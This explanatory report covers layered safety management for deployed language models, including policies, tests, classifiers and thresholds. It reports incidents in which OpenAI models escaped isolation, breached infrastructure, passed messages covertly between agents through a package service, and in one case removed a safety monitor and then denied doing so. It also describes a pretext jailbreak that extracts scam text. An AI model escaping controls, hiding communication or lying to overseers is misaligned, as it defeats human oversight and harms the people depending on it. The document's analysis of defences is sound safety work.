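# Layered Safety Management for Deployed Language Models: From Test Results to Operating Policy

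## The parts of a layered safety system

Layered safety management means using several measures at once to limit the harm a language model can do, so that one measure can catch what another misses. A language model is a program that responds to written instructions with text or computer code, and increasingly with actions on a computer. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and first makes it available. Many people use a model only through a deployer, an organisation that offers a product or service built on it, such as a bank's help line or a tutoring app.

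Roughly in order, someone writes rules, someone tests the model against them, and someone decides whether to release it. Once people are using the model, the developer or deployer runs safeguards (any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as trained refusals or restricted access), monitors for problems and fixes them. The risk that remains with all of this in place is called residual risk. No useful model has zero residual risk, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how small it has to be and who decides.

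### One request from start to finish

The following case and its numbers are invented. A man asks a general-purpose assistant to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and persuades the recipient to reply with the six-digit security code on their phone.

The developer decided what should happen in this case before the user typed anything. Its usage policy, the rules on what people may use the model for, forbids fraud. Under its more detailed behaviour specification, a written account of how the model should respond, the model should refuse to write a message that asks for someone's security code, but should explain how such scams work to a person who wants to avoid them. These documents don't stop anyone by themselves, but they set the rules that the later steps test and enforce.

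Before release, testers wrote 500 prompts about impersonating banks, and the model produced the scam message for 9 of them, a refusal rate of 98.2% against the developer's minimum of 98%. Testers also did some red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. They looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that it should refuse, and the developer fixed the ones they found. Testing is the only step that can find a weakness before it hurts anyone, but it covers only the requests that somebody thought of. Three of the 500 prompts claimed to be for staff training, and the model complied with all three, but nobody noticed because the overall refusal rate met the minimum.

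The people deciding on release had all the results and could weigh the model's weak spots against the available safeguards. They approved the model on condition that a fraud classifier ran alongside it. They reported the score in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model describing its safety tests, their results and the model's safeguards.

The man now makes his request and says that he trains bank staff to spot scams. The model is trained to refuse fraud and can use the entire conversation to distinguish a question about scams from a request for one. But it can't check whether he has that job, and it writes the message.

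The classifier is a separate program, often a language model, that scores text or model activity for signs of a given violation. It adds a second judgement from a program that does not have to be helpful to the user. It gives this exchange 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer blocks at 0.80, so the message goes through. A threshold below 0.71 would have blocked it but would also have raised the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases the classifier wrongly flags, because real trainers make similar requests.

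Over two days the same account asks for 140 versions of the message, in the names of eleven banks, and then for a web page to collect the codes. No single request scores above 0.80, but software that monitors whole accounts detects the pattern and alerts a human reviewer. Human review is slow and expensive, but people can use facts from outside the conversation. The reviewer reads a sample, reasons that no training course needs a working page for stolen codes, checks the wording against scam messages that one of the banks has published, and bans the account.

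The developer then adds 57 prompts with a training pretext, bringing the total of such prompts to 60, and the model complies with 40 of them. On the enlarged test it fails 46 times in 557, or 8.3%. The model had passed before and now fails by a wide margin, although only the test has changed. The developer retrains the model and rewrites the specification to cover training material.

Real systems have much the same parts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a usage policy, work with the teams that train the model, tests before release, classifiers that run during conversations, and warnings or bans for accounts. Instead of blocking a response, the classifiers can add instructions that steer it. To detect patterns that look harmful only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries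 for each account. Findings from one layer can also lead to changes in another. When tests before launch showed that a tool for operating computers could help people produce and spread spam, Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

### Barriers with holes

The usual model of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in complex systems. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on patient safety, describes a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt, each with holes like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open and close at random, and harm follows when holes in every barrier line up. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies the same diagram to AI under the name "defence-in-depth", the principle of using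 several safeguards because each has its limits.

Adding layers improves protection only to the extent that the layers fail in different ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven ways they can fail. It describes the extreme case: if every technique failed in the same ways, stacking them would add no protection. For the same reason, the chance that every layer fails equals the product of their individual failure rates only when the failures are independent.

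There are two reasons to doubt that they are. The first is that Reason's model describes failures that line up by chance, but a fraudster can keep trying new wordings until one passes through every layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update notes that sophisticated adversaries keep finding ways around defences.

The other reason is that the layers share parts. Anthropic uses its own Claude models to grade safety tests (with human review as a check), and its classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or extra training. A disguised request that gets past one model might well get past a closely related one. This could be rare, and one would have to measure how often it happens. In the invented case, the training pretext got past the refusal and probably lowered the classifier's score as well. The account-level monitoring caught the man because it relied on different evidence,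 the number of messages and the names of the banks.

### OpenAI's account of its own layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes one such system. It followed a failure in July, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

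According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models wrote files to an internal service for fetching software packages. They used it as a message board between agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The same service also gave them a route to the internet. This is an example of aligned holes, because one service created a hole in two barriers that looked separate.

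OpenAI now lists four layers:

- alignment, meaning training that makes the model behave as its developers intend
- security and isolation, which limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach
- blocking safeguards, which judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones
- monitoring and response

OpenAI changes how much it relies on each safeguard as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. In research, it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm by itself, so it relies on isolation and monitoring and trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. When employees start using a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation can't do much then, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Public release adds users who want to cause harm, so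 OpenAI adds further tests, outside testers for its most capable models, and investigations that can connect evidence from several accounts. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its standards.

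An incident on 20 September shows the layers partly working. Isolation failed again when an agent doing a training task that involved search exploited a mistake in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time, 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job kept running until OpenAI stopped it after two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It has also built a system called Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop but does not reduce the time people take to decide to give that instruction.

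Nearly all of this is OpenAI's description of itself. EconoTimes reports that California has sued the company over what the state says were at least 80 escapes by AI agents from testing environments. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. The account is good evidence of how a large developer organises its safety layers, but much weaker evidence of how well those layers work.

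### Everyday harms and severe harms

Most developers run two streams of safety work, and the same word can mean different things in each. One stream deals with everyday harms, meaning those that come up often, such as self-harm, fraud, harassment and the abuse of children. Some of these are as grave as anything can be for the person involved. The usage policy sets the rules for this stream. The other stream deals with severe harms from biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that act against instructions. A safety framework, which is a developer's published procedure for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its models, governs this stream.

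The main practical difference is what developers can measure. Fraud and self-harm come up all the time in chatbot conversations, so a developer can count failures and see whether the rate is falling. Nobody can estimate the rate of AI-assisted pandemics that way, so developers test how much the model could help someone who tried to cause one. Anthropic separates its tests this way. It runs safety evaluations to check whether Claude follows the usage policy. It also works with government and industry partners on risk assessments for weapons and cyber harm, which measure how much the model adds to a person's abilities.

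The consequences also differ. A user who breaches a usage policy typically gets a refusal or a warning, or loses an account, whereas a finding under a safety framework can stop a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists conditions for halting development among the elements common in such documents. The 2025 rules may not last long, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported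 in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

The two streams overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, counts election interference as a severe risk, under harmful manipulation. A single fake campaign account looks like an ordinary policy violation, but ten thousand of them might qualify as a severe risk. The streams also share tools, because classifiers for malware and harassment work in the same way and send their alerts to human reviewers.

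### Five things called a threshold

People in this field use "threshold" for at least five different limits.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely or how large a harm may be, regardless of the model's test scores. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts an event as a systemic risk if it could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident. This definition sets the size of the harm, and a stricter threshold would also limit its probability.

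A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

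The remaining kinds appeared in the bank case. The table puts all five side by side.

| Threshold | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Harm in the world | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an event that kills more than 50 people (invented) |
| Capability threshold | What the model is able to do | The Critical level for cybersecurity at OpenAI |
| Minimum test score for release | Results on a set of test prompts | At least 98% refusals on bank-fraud prompts (invented) |
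| Classifier cut-off | The score of one exchange or action | Block at 0.80 or above (invented) |
| Escalation threshold | Evidence about a flagged case | Send an account to a human after 25 exchanges above 0.60 in a week (invented) |

An escalation threshold consists of several standards, since a developer should want more evidence before banning a user than before reviewing their activity, and probably more still before contacting the police.

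Mixing these up leads to mistakes. A model that refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks may still be far above a capability threshold, because the refusal test measures what the model does when asked, while the threshold concerns what it could do if a jailbreak worked. A classifier score of 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance of fraud only if someone has checked the scores against real cases. A developer that raises its cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 to spare innocent users may let more fraud through without having explicitly decided to tolerate it. Only the risk threshold is about harm itself. The other four are proxies that somebody has to connect to it, by calculation where the data allow and otherwise by judgement.

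## Writing rules that can be tested and enforced

A refusal rate of 98% means little unless people agree on which requests the model should refuse. Published usage policies seldom specify this. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a November 2025 copy hosted by the data company Databricks, cover fraud in one line that prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". For ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for the user, OpenAI also names phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or codes), fake storefronts and false reviews. A single word such as "scams" has to cover many different schemes. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned romance scammers and found accounts posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

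Neither a tester nor a classifier can mark an answer against the word "fraud". Somebody has to write a longer rule.

### One rule, worked through

The bank case ended with the developer rewriting its specification to cover training material. The rewrite might go as follows, again with invented details.

The policy team starts by defining the harm. The model must not produce a message that is written as if from a bank, contains a request for money, a password or a security code, and would work on a real person with little or no editing. A reviewer can check each condition separately. The editing condition allows examples for journalists, teachers and bank trainers, who need to show people what a scam looks like. It is also the weakest part of the definition, because a fraudster can delete a trainer's notes in a minute. The team accepts this weakness because a two-line scam text is easy to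 find elsewhere.

The team then sorts violations by severity. A fragment that lacks the bank's name or the request for a code is low severity. A complete message that one person could send is medium. Fifty versions of the message, a list of targets or a web page for collecting codes is high, because it equips a whole operation. Testers can then give more weight to worse failures, and monitoring staff know which accounts to look at first. Anthropic's policy staff consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy) and how likely and widespread the misuse would be, but the company doesn't treat this as a formal grading system.

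A rule also needs a list of acceptable requests that resemble violations. The first version of OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec (2024), says the model should not give shoplifting methods to someone who wants to steal, but should answer a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. OpenAI conceded that a thief could misuse the shop owner's answer, and relied on its usage policy and action against accounts to address that problem.

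Finally, the team decides what the model should do in each case.

| Request | Label | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Write a text from a named bank asking for the six-digit code | Violation, medium | Refuse |
| Write fifty versions, and a page to collect the codes | Violation, high | Refuse and alert a reviewer |
| How do scammers talk people into giving up their codes? | Allowed | Answer |
| I train bank staff and need a sample scam text | Allowed within limits | Answer in part: an invented bank, no link, warning signs marked in the text |
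| I just gave my code to someone who said they were my bank | Allowed | Offer help: ring the bank on the number on the card, then change the password |

Under this rule, the man in the bank case would get a sample with an invented bank and the warning signs marked, which is much less useful to him than what he got.

Examples make a rule usable, and the best ones are hard cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company keeps its published examples few and short, and usually pairs a good response with a bad one on a prompt near the boundary. In one, the good response helps with a business plan for a tobacco company, while the bad one demands an ethical justification first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI has kept to this practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many of the examples added in October have answers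 that follow from several principles at once, so neither a reader nor the model learns what to do when the principles conflict. A plain request for a scam text is a weak example for the same reason, since almost any version of the rule would forbid fulfilling it.

Outside experts can help to find the hard cases. Anthropic works with specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to identify areas of concern, then tests its policies against those concerns by checking how the model answers challenging prompts. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to understand when Claude might give outdated voting information. This led to a banner that pointed users to an authoritative source, which shows that the right response to a problem may be something other than an answer or a refusal.

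### Two cases on which reviewers would disagree

A company that sells phishing drills to employers deploys the developer's model with standing instructions stating that every client has signed a contract. A client's security manager asks for a text that uses the name of the staff's real bank and has no warning signs marked. One reviewer would allow it because a drill has to be realistic and the employer has agreed to it. Another would refuse because the text meets every condition in the definition and a fraudster could type the same standing instructions. The reviewers disagree about whether the instructions are true, which the model can't verify. The developer can settle this by checking the company and granting an exception to that one account.

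In the other case, a woman says her mother keeps falling for scam texts and asks for a realistic one that appears to come from her mother's bank, so she can send it as a test. Suppose both reviewers know the story is true. One thinks a daughter may play a harmless trick to protect her mother. The other thinks the model should not help deceive someone who hasn't agreed to it, particularly in a real bank's name. More fact-checking can't settle this disagreement, so whoever owns the policy has to choose and write down the reason. The team here chooses a partial answer, a marked-up sample that the mother and daughter can read together.

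High overall agreement can hide disagreement on borderline cases. Suppose two reviewers label 200 examples, of which 160 are easy and 40 are borderline. They agree on every easy example and on 24 of the borderline ones. Their overall agreement is 92%, but their agreement on the borderline examples is only 60%, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two labels by tossing coins. A developer that reports only the 92% will think its rule is clearer than it is. Scoring the disputed examples separately would help it notice when a release decision depends on them.

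### What OpenAI and Anthropic fix and what they leave open

Both companies publish a usage policy and a behaviour specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority. Hard rules sit at the top, and neither a deployer nor a user can change them. They mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority, so no instruction will unlock help with a bomb. All other rules are defaults that can be changed, so a user can have the model insult them for fun. A user or deployer must ask explicitly to change a user-level default, such as objectivity, but hints in the conversation can be enough to change a guideline-level default, such as tone.

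The version of 29 October 2026 keeps this structure and regroups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models increasingly meet situations that their instructions don't address and that require judgement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. One rule, on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, changed from a hard rule to a user-level default, which a user can explicitly override. He also noticed that the new text puts more stress on violations of law when explaining the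 purpose of the hard rules. Help with bank fraud should therefore fall under the hard rules, and a deployer shouldn't be able to enable it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits certain things for everyone and sets further requirements for uses with a higher risk of harm. In a note on its 2025 revision, Anthropic gave legal, financial and employment-related products for consumers as examples of these uses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. By its account, deployers in these fields must have a qualified person review the model's recommendations, disclose that they use AI and maintain their own safety controls. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* similarly lists clearer requirements for high-stakes uses, and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement work.

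The two specifications differ more than the two usage policies do. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as an attempt to give Claude a good character. He thinks OpenAI widened the gap when it removed the style guidance and the passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and he considers the removal a mistake. OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that intelligence alone can't settle a trade-off between values. It adds that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute.

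That is a strong argument about accountability, but it doesn't show that a model trained on rules behaves better in situations nobody foresaw, where an emphasis on character ought to help. Rules are easier to test, because a tester can mark "refuses to write the message" as a pass or a fail but may need a whole conversation to judge whether a model showed care.

Neither kind of document proves how a model behaves. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then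 denied doing so. To track how well its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI published tests in March that try to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples each.

### Rules for users under 18

The correct label for some requests depends on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) covers users aged 13 to 17. The model should put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what they can expect. It should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

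Some differences are in the product rather than the model's answers. OpenAI requires ChatGPT agent users to be at least 18, and its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* explains that the Atlas browser hides explicit search results for teens by default. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's September 2025 policy had separate guidelines for deployers whose products are for children.

These rules depend on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI has been introducing a model that predicts a user's age from their account. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen rules and lets adults prove their age. A tester therefore has to run the same prompt at least three times, as an adult, as a teenager and as someone whose age is unknown. If an adult asks for a violent roleplay and gets the teen version, the tester might mistake this for excessive refusal, when the language model applied the rule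 correctly and the age prediction was wrong.

### Classifiers that read the rule

Developers traditionally train a classifier on thousands of examples sorted into fixed categories. If the policy team decides to permit marked-up training samples, engineers have to collect new examples and train the classifier again. A newer kind of classifier is a language model that receives the written policy with the conversation and checks whether the conversation breaks the policy. The team can change a rule by editing the policy text.

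OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and anyone can download and run it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of prewritten policies for it, covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay and age-restricted goods. A deployer can paste one in and use it to filter conversations as they happen or to analyse them later. With these classifiers, drafting the policy has replaced retraining as the slow step. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, and that vague rules lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

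The obvious worry is whether a model really follows the policy it receives or just falls back on its general sense of what is unsafe. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 long conversations in ten subject areas, one of them fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

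- **L0** has about 16 separate rules. Some bear on what happened in the conversation, and others only share its topic.
- **L1** has about 29 rules, because it adds exceptions and conditions. In the bank rule, the allowance for marked-up samples is an exception. A requirement to mark the warning signs whenever a user mentions training would be a condition.
- **L2** has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in an invented vocabulary so that a model has to rely on the definitions in front of it.

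The model must list every rule that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven. The table gives the share of cases in which it listed exactly those rules.

| Model and method | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
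| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

One error anywhere in the list fails the whole case, so these figures understate how accurately the models judge individual rules. Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 96.2% of the time and its errors are independent. It will get all 16 rules right in about 54% of cases (0.962¹⁶), which is GPT-5.5's score on L0. With 29 rules, the same accuracy gives 33%, close to GPT-5.5's 35.3% on L1, so the longer list may account for most of that fall. List length doesn't account for GPT-5.5's 12.9% on L2, where the same calculation predicts 28%. It also doesn't explain the collapse of gpt-oss-safeguard on L1, where its L0 accuracy would predict about 18%.

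On L0, models often made mistakes by reacting to a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. A classifier that does this would flag a model's warning to "never send anyone your code". On L1, most models made more errors on exceptions than on anything else, often by applying an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, which is the mistake the man who called himself a bank trainer was relying on.

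A deployer with a small classifier can benefit from asking it about one rule at a time, with any related exceptions attached. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard from 2.0% to 42.3% on L1 but required many more calls to the model. Longer reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, much more on L1 and L2 than on L0.

The benchmark's scores could overstate or understate how well models would apply real policies. Other language models set the correct answers by majority vote, and human experts who checked a sample agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time. An error rate of several per cent in the answers matters when models score in the fifties. The experts also removed any case they found ambiguous, so they would probably have cut the daughter's request. But a filter that only decides whether to block doesn't need to list every broken rule, and real policies don't use invented words. The tested models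 date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

### A vendor's test of 20 models

The same idea works for testing the main model. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote ten short policies, generated 25 challenging prompts from each, and had a language model grade the answers of 20 commercial models. Overall scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

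Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the tool that generated the prompts and scored the answers, and his paper concludes that developers need tools like it. He did check the automatic scoring against human judgements on a subset of answers. The bigger reason for caution is that he tested the models against his own policies, not the ones their developers trained them to follow. His impersonation policy forbids help with impersonating anyone without "explicit, verifiable consent". A chatbot can hardly verify consent, so a model could fail for writing an affectionate birthday speech in the voice of someone's uncle. The low average may therefore reflect a strict rule as much as dangerous models.

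The samples are also small. A model that passes 20 of 25 prompts scores 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 91%. Because every prompt is meant to provoke a violation, a model that refused everything would pass nearly all of them. Testing the fraud rule properly also requires similar but harmless requests, such as the trainer's, with a wrong refusal counted as an error. The study does show how quickly someone can turn a written policy into a test, and how much the result depends on the wording.

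### What a deployer inherits and what it has to do

A bank that builds a customer help line on Google's Gemini inherits the model's training and a filter that the bank can't switch off. Google Cloud says this filter protects against child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text. It recommends relying on the training and filter alone only where malicious input is unlikely, so a public help line needs additional safeguards.

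The bank can then choose how readily each of Google's adjustable filters blocks content. The filters cover sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content, and check only the model's responses. Fraud isn't among the categories Google names, so the bank would need to put its fraud rule in the model's standing instructions, or have a second, cheaper Gemini model check each message against a written policy. Google warns that a model may not follow its instructions and that a determined attacker may get past them. It is more optimistic about the second model, mentioning only a chance of "extremely rare false negatives", meaning missed violations. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this optimism. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model of the kind Google suggests for this job, listed exactly the right violations in 41% of L0 cases and 30% of L1 cases, although deciding whether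 a message is safe is an easier task.

Google can't test the help line for the bank, because the bank wrote the instructions, knows what its customers ask, and may have connected the model to their accounts. OpenAI makes a similar point about its teen policies, which it calls a starting point for deployers to adapt because they know their own products best. A system card can include results on general fraud prompts, but it won't show how the help line responds when a customer asks it to reword a message "from the bank" for a relative.

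Banks have a tradition to draw on here. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7, for the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. It expected people who had not built a model to validate it, and it expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as their own. Carried over to the help line, this would make Google responsible for documenting the model and its general tests, the product team for defining the intended use, and a separate validation team for trying to show that the product fails at it. The official template no longer stretches that far, however. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, point out that SR 26-2 replaced the old guidance in 2026 and leaves out generative and agentic AI, as too new and fast-changing. (Legal duties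 belong with the question of who sets the thresholds.)

Garcia-Lorite, of the bank BBVA, and Merino, of the insurer VidaCaixa, offer a method that a validation team can use without seeing inside the model. The team sends the same request many times, each time in a fresh session, sorts the answers by meaning, and records how often each kind occurs. It then changes the request in a realistic way, repeats the process, and compares the two sets of frequencies.

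Here is an invented example. The bank sends the trainer's request 200 times and gets 150 refusals, 44 marked-up samples and 6 usable scam texts. It then adds the words "my session starts in ten minutes", and gets 120, 56 and 24. One measure of the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

½ × (|0.75 − 0.60| + |0.22 − 0.28| + |0.03 − 0.12|) = 0.15

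The measure runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. A figure of 0.15 means that a mention of urgency changed about one answer in seven. The share of usable scam texts, which matters more, rose from 3% to 12%. If the bank puts the average cost of a usable text at £400, the expected cost per request rises from £12 to £48. To measure what its own filter contributes, the bank can then switch it on, repeat the test and count how many of the 24 texts still get through.

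The method has gaps that its inventors acknowledge. A rare response can easily fail to appear in two hundred runs, and nobody can anticipate every realistic change to a request. The results also hold only for one model with one set of instructions and settings, so the bank has to repeat the work whenever Google updates the model.

### When the versions drift apart

Test results can also go out of date when a rule changes. In the bank case, the developer's enlarged test has 557 prompts, 60 of them with a training pretext. The old specification required the model to refuse all 60, but the new rule says it should give a marked-up sample. After retraining, the model does so for 54 of them, wrongly refuses 4 and writes a usable scam text for 2. It still fails 6 of the other 497 prompts.

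Under the new rule, the model produced forbidden material in 8 of 557 answers (1.4%), and it passes. If nobody has updated the labels, the test also counts the 54 correct samples as failures, which brings the total to 62 (11.1%), and the model fails badly on the same answers. An engineer who sees only that score may train the model to refuse trainers again, undoing the policy team's new decision.

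If the classifier still applies an older, stricter rule, it blocks the permitted sample that the model writes, and a real trainer who has read the published rule sees that the product doesn't follow it. If the older rule was looser, the classifier lets through content that the developer has publicly promised to stop. If the public document is outdated, a user can lose an account for something the document still allows.

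OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some drift between the two is normal. It also says that a small part of the improvement it reports over time comes from marking older models against newer rules. A deployer who worked from the policy text that Databricks hosts, dated 7 November 2025, would miss OpenAI's latest changes, which took effect on 20 November 2026. A test written before October to check that users can't override the rule on side effects would now mark correct behaviour as wrong.

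Teams should number each version of a rule and record the number with every test result, classifier prompt and account decision. When a rule changes, they should relabel the examples it affects and score the same answers under both versions, so that a change in the rule isn't mistaken for a change in the model. This record-keeping is more important with classifiers that read a written policy, because a policy team can edit a prompt in an afternoon, long before anyone retrains the model or rewrites its tests.

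## Deriving thresholds from the harm that can be tolerated

The developer in the bank case required its model to refuse 98% of fraud prompts, and nobody asked why the figure wasn't 95% or 99.9%. That is forgivable for fraud, because the developer can watch what happens and tighten the requirement. It can't wait to learn from a biological attack, so it has to work out beforehand how capable a model can become before the risk is more than people should have to accept, and how well its safeguards must work to keep the risk below that level.

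The usual proposal is to decide how much harm is tolerable, map the routes by which a model could contribute to that harm, identify the ability that would make a route materially easier, and choose tests that show whether a model has that ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to get from the harm to the ability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, adds a way to choose the tests.

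### An invented attack, worked through

Every number in this example is invented. Each year, fifty people seek help with an attack that would kill more than 1,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, which comes to 0.0005 expected successes a year, or one attack in 2,000 years. The developer decides that its model may add at most 0.0001 a year, or one attack in 10,000 years. (Whether a company should be making this choice is a separate dispute. In the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly make it.)

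The next step is to divide the route to harm into stages. Koessler and colleagues mention five for a biological attack: having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, putting it into a usable form and releasing it. If each person has a one in ten chance of getting through each stage, multiplying the five chances gives the 1 in 100,000. This assumes the stages are independent, which isn't quite true, since someone who is good at one is probably good at the next.

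Now the developer can look for the ability that matters. Spread over fifty people, the tolerable addition is 2 in a million each, so a person's chance may rise from 10 in a million to 12. A model that lifts the odds at a single stage from 10% to 12% uses up the whole allowance. A model that can coach a beginner reliably through one stage raises the overall chance to 1 in 10,000, and adds:

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0045 expected successes a year

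This is 45 times the tolerable amount, so the developer sets its capability threshold at or below the ability to coach a beginner through a stage.

Testers won't ask people to attempt a real attack, so they choose harmless tasks that need the same skills and compare people who have the model with people who don't. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, but only about twenty to detect a rise from 10% to 50%. An affordable trial will therefore detect the large rise but miss the small one, which already exceeds the limit. For this reason, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety buffers, which place the threshold below the true limit. The buffer should be larger when the measurement is less accurate or the possible harm is worse.

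Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts to choose the test tasks. In their example, a panel judges over several rounds which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Unlike most benchmark scores, a score on those tasks can then be linked to a real-world risk, but the link is only as reliable as the panel's judgement.

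If the model crosses the threshold, the same arithmetic gives a target for the safeguards. They may let through 0.0001 ÷ 0.0045, or about 2%, of the added risk. This is harder than refusing 98% of prompts. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of getting past them, a person who tries ten times has an 18% chance of getting help at least once.

The weakness of the method shows as soon as one assumption changes.

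| Assumption changed | Expected successes added per year, without safeguards | Share of added risk that safeguards may let through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 2.2% |
| 500 people seek help, not 50 | 0.045 | 0.22% |
| 5 people seek help, not 50 | 0.00045 | 22% |
| The model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000 | 0.0495 | 0.2% |
| Each person's chance without AI is 1 in 1,000,000, not 1 in 100,000 | 0.00495 | 2.0% |

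Safeguards must stop 80% of the added risk if five people a year seek a model's help to cause harm, and 99.8% if 500 do. A developer has little basis for deciding whether to plan for five people or 500. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold most of the intelligence about how many people want to cause such harm and how capable they are.

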